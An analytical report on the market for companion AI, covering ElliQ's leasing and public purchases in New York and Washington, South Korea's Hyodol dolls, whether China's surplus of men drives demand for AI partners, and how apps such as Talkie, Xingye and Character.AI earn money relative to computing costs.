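Intuition Robotics leases ElliQ instead of selling it. ElliQ's order page lists three plans, each with a $249 starting fee: $59 a month with no commitment, $49 a month for a year, or $39 a month for two years. The longer plans require payment in advance, so a customer who wants the lowest monthly price must pay $1,185 at the start.

In March 2026 Dor Skuler, chief executive of ElliQ's maker, told the trade publication The Robot Report that thousands of older Americans had an ElliQ and that most had received it through healthcare providers, aging agencies and community programs. *ElliQ earns Washington state Medicaid support for smart care* (Hernández Dalas, 2026) reposts the interview. AARP names New York, Florida, Michigan, Wisconsin and Washington among the states where agencies give the device away, and one user it interviewed got hers from Maryland's aging commission.

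New York's program is the best documented. In May 2022 the state's Office for the Aging announced that it would put ElliQ in more than 800 homes, with local aging offices and their partners identifying the people who stood to benefit most (HomeCare (2022)). By December 2023 the state had placed 750 of the 900 devices it had acquired, according to Fortune (2023). That is about 40 a month, even though the robots were free. The slow pace may reflect case managers' workload more than older people's interest. Users also need a stable Wi-Fi connection and must speak English (Hoodline's *Lonely New York Seniors Turn To Talking Robots For Company* (2026)), which excludes some of the most isolated people in the state.

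By mid-2024 the total had reached roughly 900, and the program had become a regular budget item, at about $700,000 a year, according to The Star's *For older people who are lonely, is the solution a robot friend?* (2024). That is about $780 per device per year, or $65 a month, slightly more than a private customer pays on the most expensive plan. Some of the money may go to training or support. Hoodline still gave the figure as 750 out of 900 in March 2026, so the published figures don't show how many New Yorkers have an ElliQ now.

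Some older people seek out companion robots themselves. Monica Perez moved to Beacon, had no close friends or family nearby, and often spent weeks alone in her apartment. She told The Star that she researched companion robots and contacted several companies that were offering free products for testing. She received her first ElliQ in July 2021, before the state program existed. Her isolation clearly led to demand, but because she was looking for a free device, her case doesn't show what she would have paid.

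Washington State has gone further than New York. In March 2026 it created a billing code that lets Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, pay the full cost of ElliQ as part of home care. Fierce Healthcare's *Intuition Robotics secures Medicaid coverage for social AI robot ElliQ in Washington* reports that the state set no cap on how many eligible people can have one. According to Intuition Robotics, recipients can choose to have the device if they meet financial criteria and functional criteria, which are based on how much help they need with daily activities. They can apply through a short form on ElliQ's website, subject to state approval.

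ElliQ's maker also markets the robot to the professionals who arrange people's care. It has a page for Washington case managers with a button to order a unit and printed material on how to introduce the device to a client. The person who will live with the robot may therefore first hear of it from someone who has already decided it would be suitable.

Selling to institutions has also changed the product. Skuler told Fierce Healthcare that the company had to shift its case from ElliQ's benefits for older people to its return on investment for health plans, which took "a lot of features". ElliQ can now estimate a user's risk of falling, screen for depression and anxiety with short questionnaires, alert clinicians to changes in behavior, and help insurers improve the quality scores regulators use to judge them. A lonely older person buying a companion would be unlikely to ask for most of these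 features.

Other institutions are preparing to buy tools, or at least to decide which ones are worth buying. The Sealy Center on Aging's *The Future of Aging at Home Starts Here* (2026) describes a Texas university initiative that is evaluating tools for social isolation, along with tools for medication, mobility and chronic illness.

### How small the American market is

If "thousands" means fewer than 10,000, at most about one older American in 6,000 has an ElliQ. Roughly 600,000 older Americans use a chatbot for companionship, or at least 300,000 allowing for rounding in Pew's figure. They outnumber ElliQ's users by at least thirty to one, although the robot gets much more of the press coverage about aging and AI.

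Intuition Robotics is a private company and doesn't have to publish its revenue, but if 5,000 devices each brought in what New York pays, it would take in roughly $3.9 million a year. The Israel Innovation Authority's *Intuition Robotics LTD* lists 90 employees, whose salaries alone would probably cost more than that. The company raised $25 million in 2023 (Robotics 24/7's *Intuition Robotics Gets $25M in New Funding After Commercial Launch of ElliQ*), so investors have probably been covering part of the cost of the service. Insurers may pay more per device than New York does, and a state with no cap on enrollment could change these figures quickly.

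Jibo was an earlier attempt to sell companionship directly to households. Its makers billed it in 2014 as the first social robot for the home. It won a small, devoted following but shut down a few years later.

### South Korea's dolls

Public buyers matter even more in South Korea. Hyodol is a soft doll made to resemble a seven-year-old grandchild. It reminds its user to eat and take medication, and can converse using ChatGPT. Its maker says about 14,500 are in use across the country, counting those owned by individuals, rented out by local governments or used in nursing homes (Malay Mail's *South Korea turns to AI dolls to combat elderly loneliness* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP).

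A Korean newspaper article, *7살 손주 ‘효돌이’로 돌봄 주고받는 쌍방향 소통* (구, 2026), reports only about 500 dolls in 185 local governments, or fewer than three each. That is hard to believe, because the company had already distributed about 3,000 dolls to 50 local governments several years earlier, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Companion Robot Hyodol Caring for Elderly Living Alone*. The figure of 14,500 comes from the seller but fits the history better. The count of 185 local governments is plausible, and would be most of the country's 226 cities, counties and districts. A similar doll, Chorongi, is used in 124 local governments, according to *‘말벗 AI’에 의존하는 노인들* (구, 2026).

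South Korea has 14,500 Hyodol dolls, about one for every 700 people over 65. That makes the doll at least eight times as common among older South Koreans as ElliQ is among older Americans. South Korea's population is older than that of the United States, and a smaller share of its older people live alone, but neither fact gives a simple explanation for a gap that large. The obvious difference is that many South Korean local governments buy the dolls.

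Bang Chun-ja is 78, lives alone in Yongin and has limited contact with her daughter. A nurse recommended the doll, and the municipality supplied it. When a municipality supplies a doll, public money covers some or all of the cost, and the price matters more to the welfare department than to the user.

The municipality also has its own reasons for buying. South Korea recorded more than 3,920 "lonely deaths" in 2024, in which people died alone and were not found for some time. Some devices handed out by local authorities can detect signs of such a death. Hyodol sends daily information to users' children and social workers, and Asia Business Daily presents it as an aid to social workers who struggle to visit every day. Semafor's *ChatGPT-powered dolls are becoming caregivers in South Korea* (2025) likewise calls the dolls a first line of defense for busy care staff. A city could sensibly buy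 Hyodol for these purposes even if its residents had no interest in talking to the doll.

Many older people are interested in companion robots. A user named Yoon, who has one called Dasom, thinks the government should give robots like it to more older people (*Can AI robots replace family?*). The health ministry seems to agree, and is preparing a national program after seeing how well older users responded to the local ones. Yoon's enthusiasm is real demand in that he wants the product, but he wants the government to pay for it, so the number of people who get one will depend on the government's budget.

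### Counting conversations

Institutional buyers need some evidence that people use the devices, and they most often cite interactions per day. In New York, users averaged more than 30 a day by 2023, according to Robotics 24/7. Greg Olsen, the director of the state's aging office, said of the program's results that year that "the data speaks for itself" (Finger Lakes Daily News). A later New York figure was 37 interactions and 23 minutes a day. ElliQ's page for case managers advertises more than 45 interactions a day, and the pilot that preceded Washington's Medicaid decision reported 60.

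Twenty-three minutes divided among 37 interactions is about 37 seconds each, enough for a greeting, a reminder or a question about the weather. ElliQ also starts many of these interactions itself, so its maker could probably raise the count by programming it to start more, even if users didn't want more conversation.

Participants in the Washington pilot averaged 145 health-related and 130 wellness-related activities a year, such as exercise and mindfulness. At 60 interactions a day, they had about 21,900 interactions a year. Even if each activity took ten interactions, these activities would account for only about an eighth of the total. Most of the rest was presumably chat, games, music and reminders. That may be what a person living alone wants from the device, but the state is paying for help with independent living, and a daily count of interactions doesn't measure how much of that help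 the device provides or whether anyone is less lonely.

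## Do sex-ratio imbalances drive demand for AI partners?

Young single men are more likely than retirees to use chatbots, and China has tens of millions more men than women. Patel and Kostovic based their case for AI girlfriends on this surplus. They expected the men left without wives to be "incredibly lonely", and thought AI partners would satisfy lonely people better than the livestreamers and influencers many already follow.

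### How the shortage of girls arose

In much of China and India, sons traditionally inherit the family's wealth and support their parents in old age, while daughters join their husbands' families. Once ultrasound could show the sex of a fetus, some parents who wanted a son aborted girls. *Trends in female-selective abortion among Asian diasporas* attributes almost all of the girls missing at birth to this practice, which was most common among parents who already had one or two daughters.

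In China, the missing girls were mostly second or later children. For the year 2000, *Marriage Squeeze, Never-Married Proportion, and Mean Age at First Marriage in China* (Jiang, Feldman and Li, 2013) used ratios of 107 boys per 100 girls among first children, 152 among second children and 159 among later ones. Most parents accepted whichever sex came first. The One-Child Policy allowed some rural families a second child, and many of those who already had a girl made sure that the second was a boy. If there are two first children for every second child, the first two ratios combine to about 120 boys per 100 girls.

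Births have since become more balanced. According to The Economist's *The stunning decline of the preference for having boys* (2025), China's ratio fell from a peak of 117.8 in 2006 to 109.8 in 2024, and India's fell from 109.6 in 2010 to 106.8. Some official Chinese figures put China's peak slightly above 120. South Korea's ratio was 115.7 in 1990 and is now normal. But a girl born in 2024 won't turn 25 until 2049, so the marriage market of the next two decades depends on people already born.

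### From births to marriages

Suppose that 120 boys and 100 girls are born in the same year, all of them survive, and all want to marry someone their own age. Then 20 of the 120 men, or one in six, won't find wives. At the normal ratio of 105 boys to 100 girls, five of the 105 men would be left over, or one in 21.

Husbands are usually a little older than their wives, and this makes the shortage worse when births are falling. If men marry women two years younger and births fall by 5% a year, 120 boys will look for wives among 100 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 90 girls. One man in four then has no partner. Falling births can produce a squeeze even if parents never select for sex:

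| Boys per 100 girls at birth | Men per 100 women if births are steady | If births fall 2% a year | If births fall 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 105 | 109 | 116 |
| 120 | 120 | 125 | 133 |

Men can also postpone the problem by marrying later. Jiang and colleagues cite an estimate that if the age gap between spouses grew to eight years by 2050, only about 5% of Chinese men would never marry, the historical rate, even with 15% more men than women. If the gap grows from two years to eight while 40 birth years of men marry, those men can draw on 46 birth years of women, which is 15% more. This works only while the gap keeps growing, and it leaves fewer women for the men who come next. It also fails if each new cohort of women is much smaller than the last.

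The imbalance looks far more severe among people who are still single. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a village-sized marriage market of 120 men and 100 women. After 80 couples marry, 40 men and 20 women remain, so the ratio rises from 1.2 to 2 although nobody has left. This explains some startling figures, such as the roughly 500 single men per 100 single women at age 35 that Patel and Kostovic report for rural China in 2010. Nearly all women have married by that age. Isabelle Attané's *Being a single man in rural China* puts the national shares at 97% of women and 92% of men. Even with equal numbers of men and women, those rates would leave 8 single men for every 3 single women.

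In China, the sex ratio would probably leave fewer than one man in six without a partner. Using the 2020 census, Rossi and Xiao (2025) found in *Left over or opting out?* that the ratio among people born between 1981 and 2000 peaked at 113 men per 100 women. At that ratio, about one man in nine would have no partner his own age. The 2000 census had counted 117 to 120 boys per 100 girls among newborns, but some of the missing girls were probably alive and unreported because their parents had broken the birth limits.

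### Checking the 30 and 41 million

Patel and Kostovic took their projections from the demographer Kuangshi Huang, who expected a surplus of 30 million men in 2028 and 41.4 million in 2043. Other demographers give similar figures. Jiang and colleagues cite a projection by Chen of 30 million in 2025 and 40 million in 2040, and *The effect of masculinization of births on the marriage market*, from France's national institute for demographic studies (INED), projects 41 million in 2041. The Economist's *China's alarming sex imbalance* (2025) used the 2020 census and UN projections and got a smaller number, mainly because it covered a narrower age range.

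| Projection | Who it covers | Year | Surplus of men |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist | Men aged 23–37, women aged 22–36 | 2027 | 22.5 million |
| Chen | People aged 20–49 | 2025 | 30 million |
| Huang | People of marriageable age | 2028 | 30 million |
| Chen | People aged 20–49 | 2040 | 40 million |
| INED | People over 22 | 2041 | 41 million |
| Huang | People of marriageable age | 2043 | 41.4 million |

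Heng's *China census* reports that the 2020 census also counted 34.9 million more males than females across all ages. That figure includes boys too young to marry, but the surplus of women among older people lowers it.

The figures of 30 and 41 million are sound as counts of how many more men than women there will be. Patel and Kostovic describe this surplus as men "who can never get married" and compare their number with the population of Canada. But a surplus counted in one year doesn't show that these men can never marry, because some will marry later, and some will marry women who are younger, divorced or from abroad.

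They also cite Jiang and colleagues for the claim that 16% of the men reaching marriageable age in 2028 will never have a chance to marry. That figure comes from a period table, which assumes that a man will experience a single year's marriage rates over his whole life. If many men are postponing marriage that year, the table overstates how many will never marry. Jiang and colleagues also followed actual birth cohorts through life. On that measure, under 5% of the men turning 50 before 2035 will never have married, and the share rises to over 10% in 2044 and 13% in 2050.

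Even the cohort projection is out of date, because it assumes that women will keep marrying at the rates of 2000, when almost all of them married young. The share of Chinese women aged 25 to 29 who were unmarried rose from 9% in 2000 to 43% in 2023, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Why China’s marriage crisis matters* (2025). Many of these women will marry later, but if more of them never do, more men will stay single too, for a reason unrelated to births in the 1990s.

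### How much of men's singleness comes from the sex ratio?

Rossi and Xiao tried to separate these causes. They calculated that the share of never-married adults who married within a year fell between 1999 and 2019, from 10.8% to 5.7% for men and from 18.5% to 9.1% for women. Their method assumes that two kinds of people place a high value on marrying each other if they do so often relative to how many of each stay single. They measured that value in 1999, held it constant, and simulated the next twenty years with different populations entering the marriage market.

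The worsening sex ratio explained 13% of the fall in men's marriage rate. Had the ratio not worsened, roughly 6.4% of single men would have married in 2019 instead of 5.7%. Rising education explained 45%, partly because educated people marry later and partly because educated women seldom marry less educated men. Most of the remainder came from a decline in the value of marriage. The sex ratio mattered more in the countryside, and it will matter more everywhere as the most imbalanced cohorts reach their late twenties. In 2019 many of those men were still in their teens or early twenties.

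According to Rossi and Xiao, China had about 93 million never-married men aged roughly 19 and over at the end of 2019, and 56 million never-married women.

| Education | Never-married men | Never-married women | Men per 100 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attended high school | 57.2 million | 45.9 million | 125 |
| Did not attend high school | 36.0 million | 10.4 million | 346 |

Although most single men had been to high school, about 70% of the surplus was among those who hadn't. These men tend to live in the countryside, which many young women leave for city jobs and husbands. The Economist reports that there are 106 young men per 100 young women in urban areas and 120 in rural ones. According to Jiang and colleagues, 38% of illiterate men in their early forties had never married in 2010, compared with under 3% of those who had finished junior middle school. In a survey of 119 villages reported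 by Sixth Tone, 46% of households said that older single men there had serious difficulty finding wives.

### Do the surplus men have AI girlfriends?

If a shortage of women drives demand for AI partners, men should make up most companion app users in China, and a larger share than in countries without a shortage. The United States is a natural comparison because its sex ratio at birth is close to normal and it has no comparable surplus of young men. Its whole population has 96 males per 100 females, compared with 105 in China (Columbia Business School), though older women account for part of that difference.

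The available evidence suggests otherwise. *Why America Builds AI Girlfriends and China Makes AI Boyfriends*, published in October 2025 by Zilan Qian, a fellow at the Oxford China Policy Lab, gives the results of a scan of the 110 most popular companion platforms. The ratio of male to female users was about 7:3 on the 55 largest platforms, and 8:2 among users aged 18 to 24. More than half of the companies behind the platforms were American, and only 10% were Chinese. Another market report that Qian cites found "girlfriend" in the names of 17% of companion apps and "boyfriend" in 4%. In China, by contrast, the leading apps mostly display male characters, and many market analysts think the users are mainly women. Product managers there often design for a woman between 25 and 35.

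Both halves of this contrast are less certain than they sound. The figures for the global platforms are SimilarWeb's estimates of who visits websites, and the scan left out general assistants, so it may have missed many women. Qian counted 44,000 members in Reddit's AI girlfriend forum and fewer than 100 in forums for AI boyfriends. But r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, the forum that Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied, had more than 27,000 members, and ChatGPT was far more common there than Character.AI or Replika. Among American internet users in general, the Elon survey found that men and women differed only modestly in turning to AI when lonely.

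There is even less evidence for the claim about China. Qian says that comprehensive user data are lacking. Zhang and Lu (2024) wrote in *China's AI Boyfriends* that an overwhelming majority of users were women, but gave no count. Lai and Cheon (2026) say in *Fast-food Intimacy* that most people in China who adopt AI for romance are women, and cite two earlier papers, one of which is a study of women. The most visible discussions are on Xiaohongshu, a social network whose users are mostly female, and men who use AI girlfriends may not post about them there.

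Still, several observers agree, and the companies have a financial incentive to know their customers. If men facing a shortage of women were buying AI girlfriends in large numbers, it would be odd for so many developers to build AI boyfriends. The American evidence also shows that AI girlfriends can attract a large male audience without such a shortage.

Knowing which sex makes up most users doesn't show how much the surplus of men adds to demand. The Economist's ratio of 119 men per 100 women implies 19 surplus men. If they used AI partners twice as often as other men, total male use would be (100 + 2 × 19) ÷ 119 = 1.16 times what it would be if all men used them equally. Twice as often is a reasonable guess, because Americans with few close relationships were about twice as likely as those with many to turn to AI when lonely. For the surplus to double male use, those 19 men would have to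 use AI partners about seven times as often as the others. A 16% increase would matter to a company, but other differences between the Chinese and American markets could easily obscure it.

More men are single for other reasons than because of the sex ratio. The Economist reports that the unmarried share of Chinese men aged 25 to 39 rose from 13% in 2006 to 30% in 2022. By Rossi and Xiao's estimates, the sex ratio accounts for only a small part of the decline in marriage.

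### Money and access in the countryside

Qian's explanation is that educated women in cities are more likely than rural men to come across AI companions. Rural men have less exposure to AI and less experience of becoming attached to fictional characters. Their families also put strong pressure on them to find a wife and continue the family line.

That pressure can use up whatever money they have. Jiang and colleagues describe bride prices and wedding costs that run to dozens of times what farming parents earn in a year. Many young men therefore leave for the city after junior middle school to save for a marriage. Families also try to provide better houses to make their sons more attractive as husbands. Where women are scarce, then, families first respond by spending more to compete for a wife, and an AI girlfriend can't give parents the grandchildren they want.

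Poverty better explains why people don't pay for companion apps than why they don't use them, since most have a free version. In the United States, poorer companion users were more likely than richer ones to turn to AI when lonely. If rural Chinese men have phones but seldom talk to AI companions, unfamiliarity or lack of interest is a more likely reason than price. Usage figures by county and education would show whether these men really are absent from the market, but published accounts of China's market mostly describe them indirectly.

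### Are educated women giving up on marriage?

Many Chinese women have reasons to be wary of marriage. Zhang and Lu mention weak legal protection against domestic violence and in divorce, discrimination at work, and pressure from relatives on those who stay single. An AI boyfriend offers romance without those risks. Four Chinese women who discussed their AI companions on a technology podcast all said the companions provided something missing from their offline lives.

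Alternatively, these women may want to marry but be unable to find anyone suitable. *Sex and the City* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that highly educated women increasingly live in rich cities, where service jobs are plentiful, while less educated men remain in poorer regions. Women still tend to marry men of equal or higher status. In the paper's model, removing the differences between men and women in education and location would cut the share of women who are single by about 30%, and by more than half among women with degrees. The paper also cites surveys from 2018 and 2020 in which most single people said they still wanted to marry.

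Rossi and Xiao give more weight to changing attitudes, attributing 52% of the fall in women's marriage rate to a decline in the value of marriage. In a 2006 survey, about 40% of the older cohorts agreed that even the worst marriage was better than being single, but fewer than 30% of the younger ones did. Rossi and Xiao also find that women have become more willing to marry less educated men, whereas Fang, Huang and colleagues find that women still prefer not to.

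Both accounts can be true, because a woman can want to marry and still think that none of the men she meets is worth it. Both also fit an interest in AI boyfriends, but neither paper measured chatbot use. I2SC's *AI Girlfriend or AI Boyfriend?* argues that women significantly outnumber men among highly educated single people in Chinese cities. Across the whole country, however, single men outnumber single women even among those who attended high school, so the number of single women in cities can't by itself explain a female majority among users. If women are the majority, they must be more likely than men to use these apps, or the apps must suit them better.

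### Games made for women

Otome games, a Japanese genre whose name means "maiden games", let a player pursue romances with several male characters through a branching story. They had a large paying audience in China before companion apps existed, so Chinese developers already knew how to sell fictional boyfriends. The companion app Xingye borrows the genre's characters and storylines, as well as the collectible cards and in-app currency of mobile games. The first character it recommended to Zhang and Lu was a ruthless mafia boss to whom the user's father owed a million.

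A developer who copies a successful genre will attract the people who already like it, so the female majority may reflect what companies chose to build at least as much as what women want. Qian also points to companies' choices in the global market, but there they have often overlooked women's sexual desires and dismissed men's wish for gentler companionship as too feminine.

Chinese women do not necessarily like the available AI boyfriends, either. Lai and Cheon interviewed 16 users, mostly women, of an AI boyfriend on the social app Soul. Many thought it confessed its love and used pet names far too early, often in the first or second exchange. They also had to keep reminding it of things they had told it.

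### What China's ban on pornography removes

Many of the global platforms in Qian's scan charge a subscription for explicit pictures and conversations. A product that makes money this way can't operate legally in China, where pornography is illegal even for adults.

Regulators and state media have acted on this, as the record of closures shows. MiniMax's first companion app, Glow, launched in October 2022, gained nearly five million users within four months, and disappeared from China's app stores in March 2023. MiniMax then built Talkie for foreign markets and Xingye, which complies with censorship, for China. Tencent withdrew its companion chatbot Weiban from Chinese platforms after the state broadcaster criticized sexual content in such apps. Weiban is now available only abroad, where Zhang and Lu found that it may have become more explicit. Most of this happened well before China's 2026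 rule on humanlike AI.

One reader commented under Qian's article that the ban could explain the whole contrast. If men everywhere want sexual AI girlfriends more than women want sexual AI boyfriends, banning such products will leave mostly female customers, whatever the sex ratio. Some male demand may also be hidden. In August 2024 the state news agency Xinhua described pornographic chatbot apps with more than 500,000 users, many of them university students. It didn't give the users' sex, but even if many were men, the students among them are not the rural bachelors that the surplus argument is about.

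The ban affects women as well. AlienChat was popular partly because it reportedly did not screen for forbidden phrases. When it closed in April 2024, fans mourned it as a "dead husband". Lai and Cheon's interviewees found that moderation made sexual topics difficult or risky to raise. The remaining apps therefore do not simply reflect what women prefer.

The ban is probably the most important of these explanations for the lack of AI girlfriends, because it directly removes products that sell well to men elsewhere. The existing audience for otome games better explains why women took up AI boyfriends. Comparing the users of Talkie and Xingye would help, since the same company makes both. If Talkie's users are mostly male and Xingye's mostly female, the rules and culture around the product matter more than the developer's habits, though the two apps also serve different populations.

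### The opposite imbalance in old age

Later in life, the shortage of women becomes a shortage of men. Chinese women live about three years longer than men and tend to marry men older than themselves, so wives usually outlive their husbands. Rossi and Xiao note that 30% of unmarried women in the 2020 census were widows, while only 11% of unmarried men were widowers.

A shortage of partners doesn't seem to be enough to create demand for AI partners. If it were, widows should be among the main users of AI boyfriends, but few older Americans use a chatbot for companionship, and robots such as ElliQ and Hyodol don't offer romance. Many widows may not want another partner, human or artificial. Over 99.5% of single Chinese people aged 70 or older stay single, which could reflect either a lack of suitable men or a lack of interest.

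China's older population will also include more men who never married. They will have no wives to look after them, and most will have no children, in a countryside that still relies heavily on families for care. *High sex ratios in rural China* found that well-being declined with age among never-married men. These men may need company more at 65 than at 30, and by then local governments might be paying for it.

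### Comparing regions

The most direct test would compare parts of China with each other, because the ban on pornography applies in all of them. Researchers would need the sex ratio of each county's children in the 2000 census and a survey asking those people, as adults, whether they use any AI partner, including ChatGPT and foreign or illegal apps. They should group people by where they grew up. Otherwise, a man who left a village with few women to work in a Shenzhen factory would be counted under Shenzhen's sex ratio instead of his village's.

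Comparing men with women from the same counties would help separate the effect of the sex ratio from other local differences. Suppose that 6% of men and 5% of women from balanced counties have an AI partner, compared with 9% of men and 7% of women from counties with many extra men. A shortage of men can't explain the 2-point increase among women, so something else about those counties, such as better internet access, probably raised use for both sexes. Only the remaining point of the men's 3-point increase would be evidence that the shortage of women matters, and even that could have another cause if men and women respond differently to the same local conditions.

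Economists have used China's sex ratios to study household saving and crime, and could study demand for AI partners the same way. In South Korea, they could compare men born around 1990, who grew up with far fewer girls than boys, with men born after the ratio recovered. India would be harder to study because its imbalance varies widely between regions that also differ in income, language and marriage customs.

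## How do companion AI companies earn money, and when does longer use pay?

Most people who use companion AI pay nothing for it. The clearest evidence is the prospectus that MiniMax, the Chinese developer of Talkie and Xingye, had to publish before it listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. It shows that in the first nine months of 2025, the two apps averaged 20.1 million monthly users and brought in $18.75 million, or about ten cents per user per month.

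| Talkie and Xingye | January–September 2024 | January–September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | $9.9 million | $11.2 million |
| Subscriptions | $2.9 million | $6.6 million |
| In-app purchases | $0.7 million | $1.0 million |
| Average monthly users | 12.4 million | 20.1 million |
| People who paid at least once | 0.49 million | 1.39 million |

Advertising supplied 60% of revenue in 2025, down from 73% a year earlier. The number of users grew by 62% over that year while advertising revenue grew by 13%, so advertising revenue per user fell by about 30%. Subscription revenue more than doubled. The 1.39 million people who paid spent an average of $5.44 each over the nine months, or 60 cents a month, so many must have made one small purchase or subscribed only briefly.

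MiniMax's later accounts combine the companion apps with its other consumer products. Together they earned $53.1 million in 2025, according to the company's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), and $42.6 million in the first half of 2026, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). The second figure is double that for the first half of 2025. But the total includes Hailuo AI, a video generator that already earned nearly as much as Talkie and Xingye in 2025, so the growth is poor evidence of a boom in companion AI.

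### What customers buy

Character.AI earns about as little per user as MiniMax does. Sacra's *character ai*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, puts the company's annualized revenue at $30 million in July 2025, when it had about 20 million monthly users. That is 12.5 cents per user per month. If all the money came from its $9.99 monthly subscription, roughly 250,000 people, or one user in 80, would be subscribers. Subscribers get faster replies, priority at busy times and voice calls with characters. Character.AI has also begun selling ads in its social feed to companies such as Yelp and Webtoon.

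Luka, the American company behind Replika, is private and publishes no accounts. In 2024 it charged about $20 for a month of its paid plan, or about $70 for a year in advance. Luka has a stronger incentive to keep monthly customers interested, because they can stop paying the next month, while annual customers have already paid for the year. Until renewal, each conversation with an annual customer costs Luka money and earns it nothing more. Chai, another private company, has sold subscriptions to people who want to send more messages than its free version allows.

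Most companies give away a basic version and charge for extras. Qian found that eight of the ten most visited companion platforms did so. Paying customers could typically have longer conversations, see explicit images without blurring, and get a companion that remembered more of what they had told it. When Zhang and Lu tried the Chinese app X-Her in 2024, it sold separate tokens for chatting and for better memory. Selling chat by the token makes longer use profitable whenever a token's price exceeds the cost of the reply. Memory, by contrast, becomes more valuable as the user's history with the companion grows.

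Xingye's third source of income is collectible cards. Users buy an in-app currency and spend it on random draws of illustrated cards, a system known as "gacha" that many mobile games use. Each card shows a character in a different guise and unlocks a new opening line. Someone determined to get a rare card can spend a lot in one evening, even if they chat very little.

Card draws appear to contribute much less to Xingye's revenue than Zhang and Lu implied by describing them as the way the app makes money. According to MiniMax's accounts, in-app purchases of every kind made up only 5% of revenue from Talkie and Xingye over nine months of 2025, or less than $1 million. Card collectors may also account for some subscription revenue, since subscribers get extra chances to generate cards, but advertising brought in more than subscriptions and in-app purchases combined.

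Users who create popular characters can also earn money from them. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues, 2025) found that some platforms base the payment on measures such as the number of messages a character attracts. One site, craveu.ai, paid $120 to $180 for characters with high engagement. On Xingye, card creators receive 2% of the revenue from their cards. A creator paid by the message has a reason to write a character that users find hard to stop talking to, even if the platform's staff never ask for one.

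Devices earn money in other ways. ElliQ's private customers pay a monthly lease, while public agencies pay for most of the units in use. Neither group pays more when users talk more, though an agency may consider the number of conversations when deciding whether to renew. Friend, an American pendant that listens to its wearer and sends messages, went on sale in 2025 for $129 with no subscription, so each conversation after the sale only adds to its maker's costs.

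It is harder to tell whether general assistants earn more from longer use. ChatGPT is more popular among American companion users than any companion app. It has offered a flat $20 monthly plan since 2023, and OpenAI began testing advertisements on the free version in early 2026. Companionship accounts for a small share of ChatGPT's messages, so OpenAI would have little reason to build its pricing around that use.

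### What a conversation costs

The developer pays for computing power every time a user sends a message, because the language model has to process the message and some of the earlier conversation to generate a reply. A social network can show an old video to one more person for almost nothing, but a companion app has to produce a new reply for each user.

These costs have exceeded what the apps earned. In the first nine months of 2024, all of MiniMax's consumer revenue came from Talkie and Xingye. *Financial Information*, a chapter of MiniMax's prospectus, gives that revenue as $13.5 million and the cost of delivering its consumer products as $16.7 million. The company spent $1.24 for every dollar it took in, before paying for research, promotion or salaries in other departments. Some of the $16.7 million probably went to a free assistant app that earned nothing.

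A year later, the gross margin on MiniMax's consumer products had improved to 4.7%, meaning that about five cents of each dollar of sales remained after the cost of delivering the service. Its sales of AI models to businesses had a gross margin of 69.4%. The consumer figure includes video, which takes a lot of computing power, so the margins on Talkie and Xingye may have been higher.

Character.AI has a similar problem. Its revenue is $30 million a year, or about $82,000 a day, and Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch* reports that it handles more than a billion queries a day. That is about eight cents of revenue per thousand queries. A technical change in January 2026 halved the cost of each token, the small unit of text that a model reads and writes. Without such savings, more chatting by people who pay nothing could have left Character.AI worse off.

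### The value of a customer

A simple formula shows when longer use by a subscriber is profitable:

Customer value = (monthly revenue − cost per hour × hours per month) ÷ monthly churn

The part in brackets is what the company keeps from one customer in one month. Dividing it by churn is the same as multiplying it by the number of months an average customer stays. If 20% of customers leave each month, a new customer pays for the first month and has an 80% chance of paying for the second, a 64% chance for the third, and so on. These chances, including the certain first month, add up to 1 ÷ 0.20 = 5, so the average customer pays for five months.

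Suppose a subscriber pays $15 and chats for 30 hours a month, each hour costs the company $0.05, and 20% of subscribers cancel each month. The company keeps $15 − $0.05 × 30 = $13.50 a month from each subscriber, who is worth an average of $13.50 ÷ 0.20 = $67.50 over the whole subscription.

Suppose that a redesign doubles chatting to 60 hours a month, leaving the company only $12 a month from the customer. If the redesign also cuts churn to 15%, the customer's value rises to 12 ÷ 0.15 = $80. If churn falls only to 18%, the value falls to $66.70, and the company is worse off after paying for the extra 30 hours of conversation a month.

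The redesign breaks even at a churn rate of 17.8%. A redesign pays off only if churn falls by a larger proportion than the monthly margin does. Here the margin fell by 11%, from $13.50 to $12, so churn had to fall by more than 11%.

As models get cheaper to run, companies gain more from designs that lengthen conversations. At $0.025 an hour, the customer is worth $71.25 with 30 hours of use and 20% churn, and $75 with 60 hours and 18% churn. The redesign that lost money at the old cost now makes money, although its effect on users is the same.

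At a computing cost of $0.05 an hour, a subscriber paying $9.99 a month would have to chat for 200 hours a month, or more than six hours a day, to cost the company more than the fee. Computing costs therefore limit the incentive to prolong use mainly among free users, who are the large majority.

A churn rate of 20% may even be low for a companion app. MiniMax doesn't publish churn, but its user counts allow a rough estimate. Talkie and Xingye gained 51 million new users in the first nine months of 2025, or 5.7 million a month. Yet they averaged 20.1 million monthly users, slightly fewer than the roughly 21.6 million the prospectus implies for the last quarter of 2024. So at least as many people must have left as joined, which puts churn at about 28% a month. The estimate counts devices rather than people and includes many who opened the app once, so paying customers probably leave more slowly.

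The formula leaves out the cost of finding customers. In the same nine months, MiniMax spent $36.2 million on promotion and gained 96.9 million new users across its consumer products, or 37 cents per new user. Talkie and Xingye also earned about 37 cents per new user, before computing costs. In 2024, MiniMax spent 81 cents per new user and the two apps earned 23 cents. MiniMax responded by cutting promotion. A company whose revenue per new user barely covers promotion has a strong reason to keep its existing users.

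It also leaves out any value the conversations have as data. Zhang and Lu guessed in 2024 that the greatest benefit of companion apps to MiniMax was training data for its models, since subscriptions and card sales couldn't pay for training. The accounts support only the point about revenue. Talkie and Xingye earned $19.5 million in 2024, while MiniMax spent $189 million on research and development. MiniMax says its users provide valuable feedback for improving its products, but doesn't put a price on it. If the data are valuable enough, MiniMax could still benefit from encouraging chats that lose money.

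### How advertising changes the result

A subscriber pays the same fee for one hour of use or sixty, but a company that sells advertising can earn more from longer use because it can show more advertisements. MiniMax earns its advertising revenue when users view or click on advertisements, and its prospectus links future growth in this revenue to higher engagement.

For a free user, the formula becomes:

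Customer value = (advertising revenue per hour − cost per hour) × hours per month ÷ monthly churn

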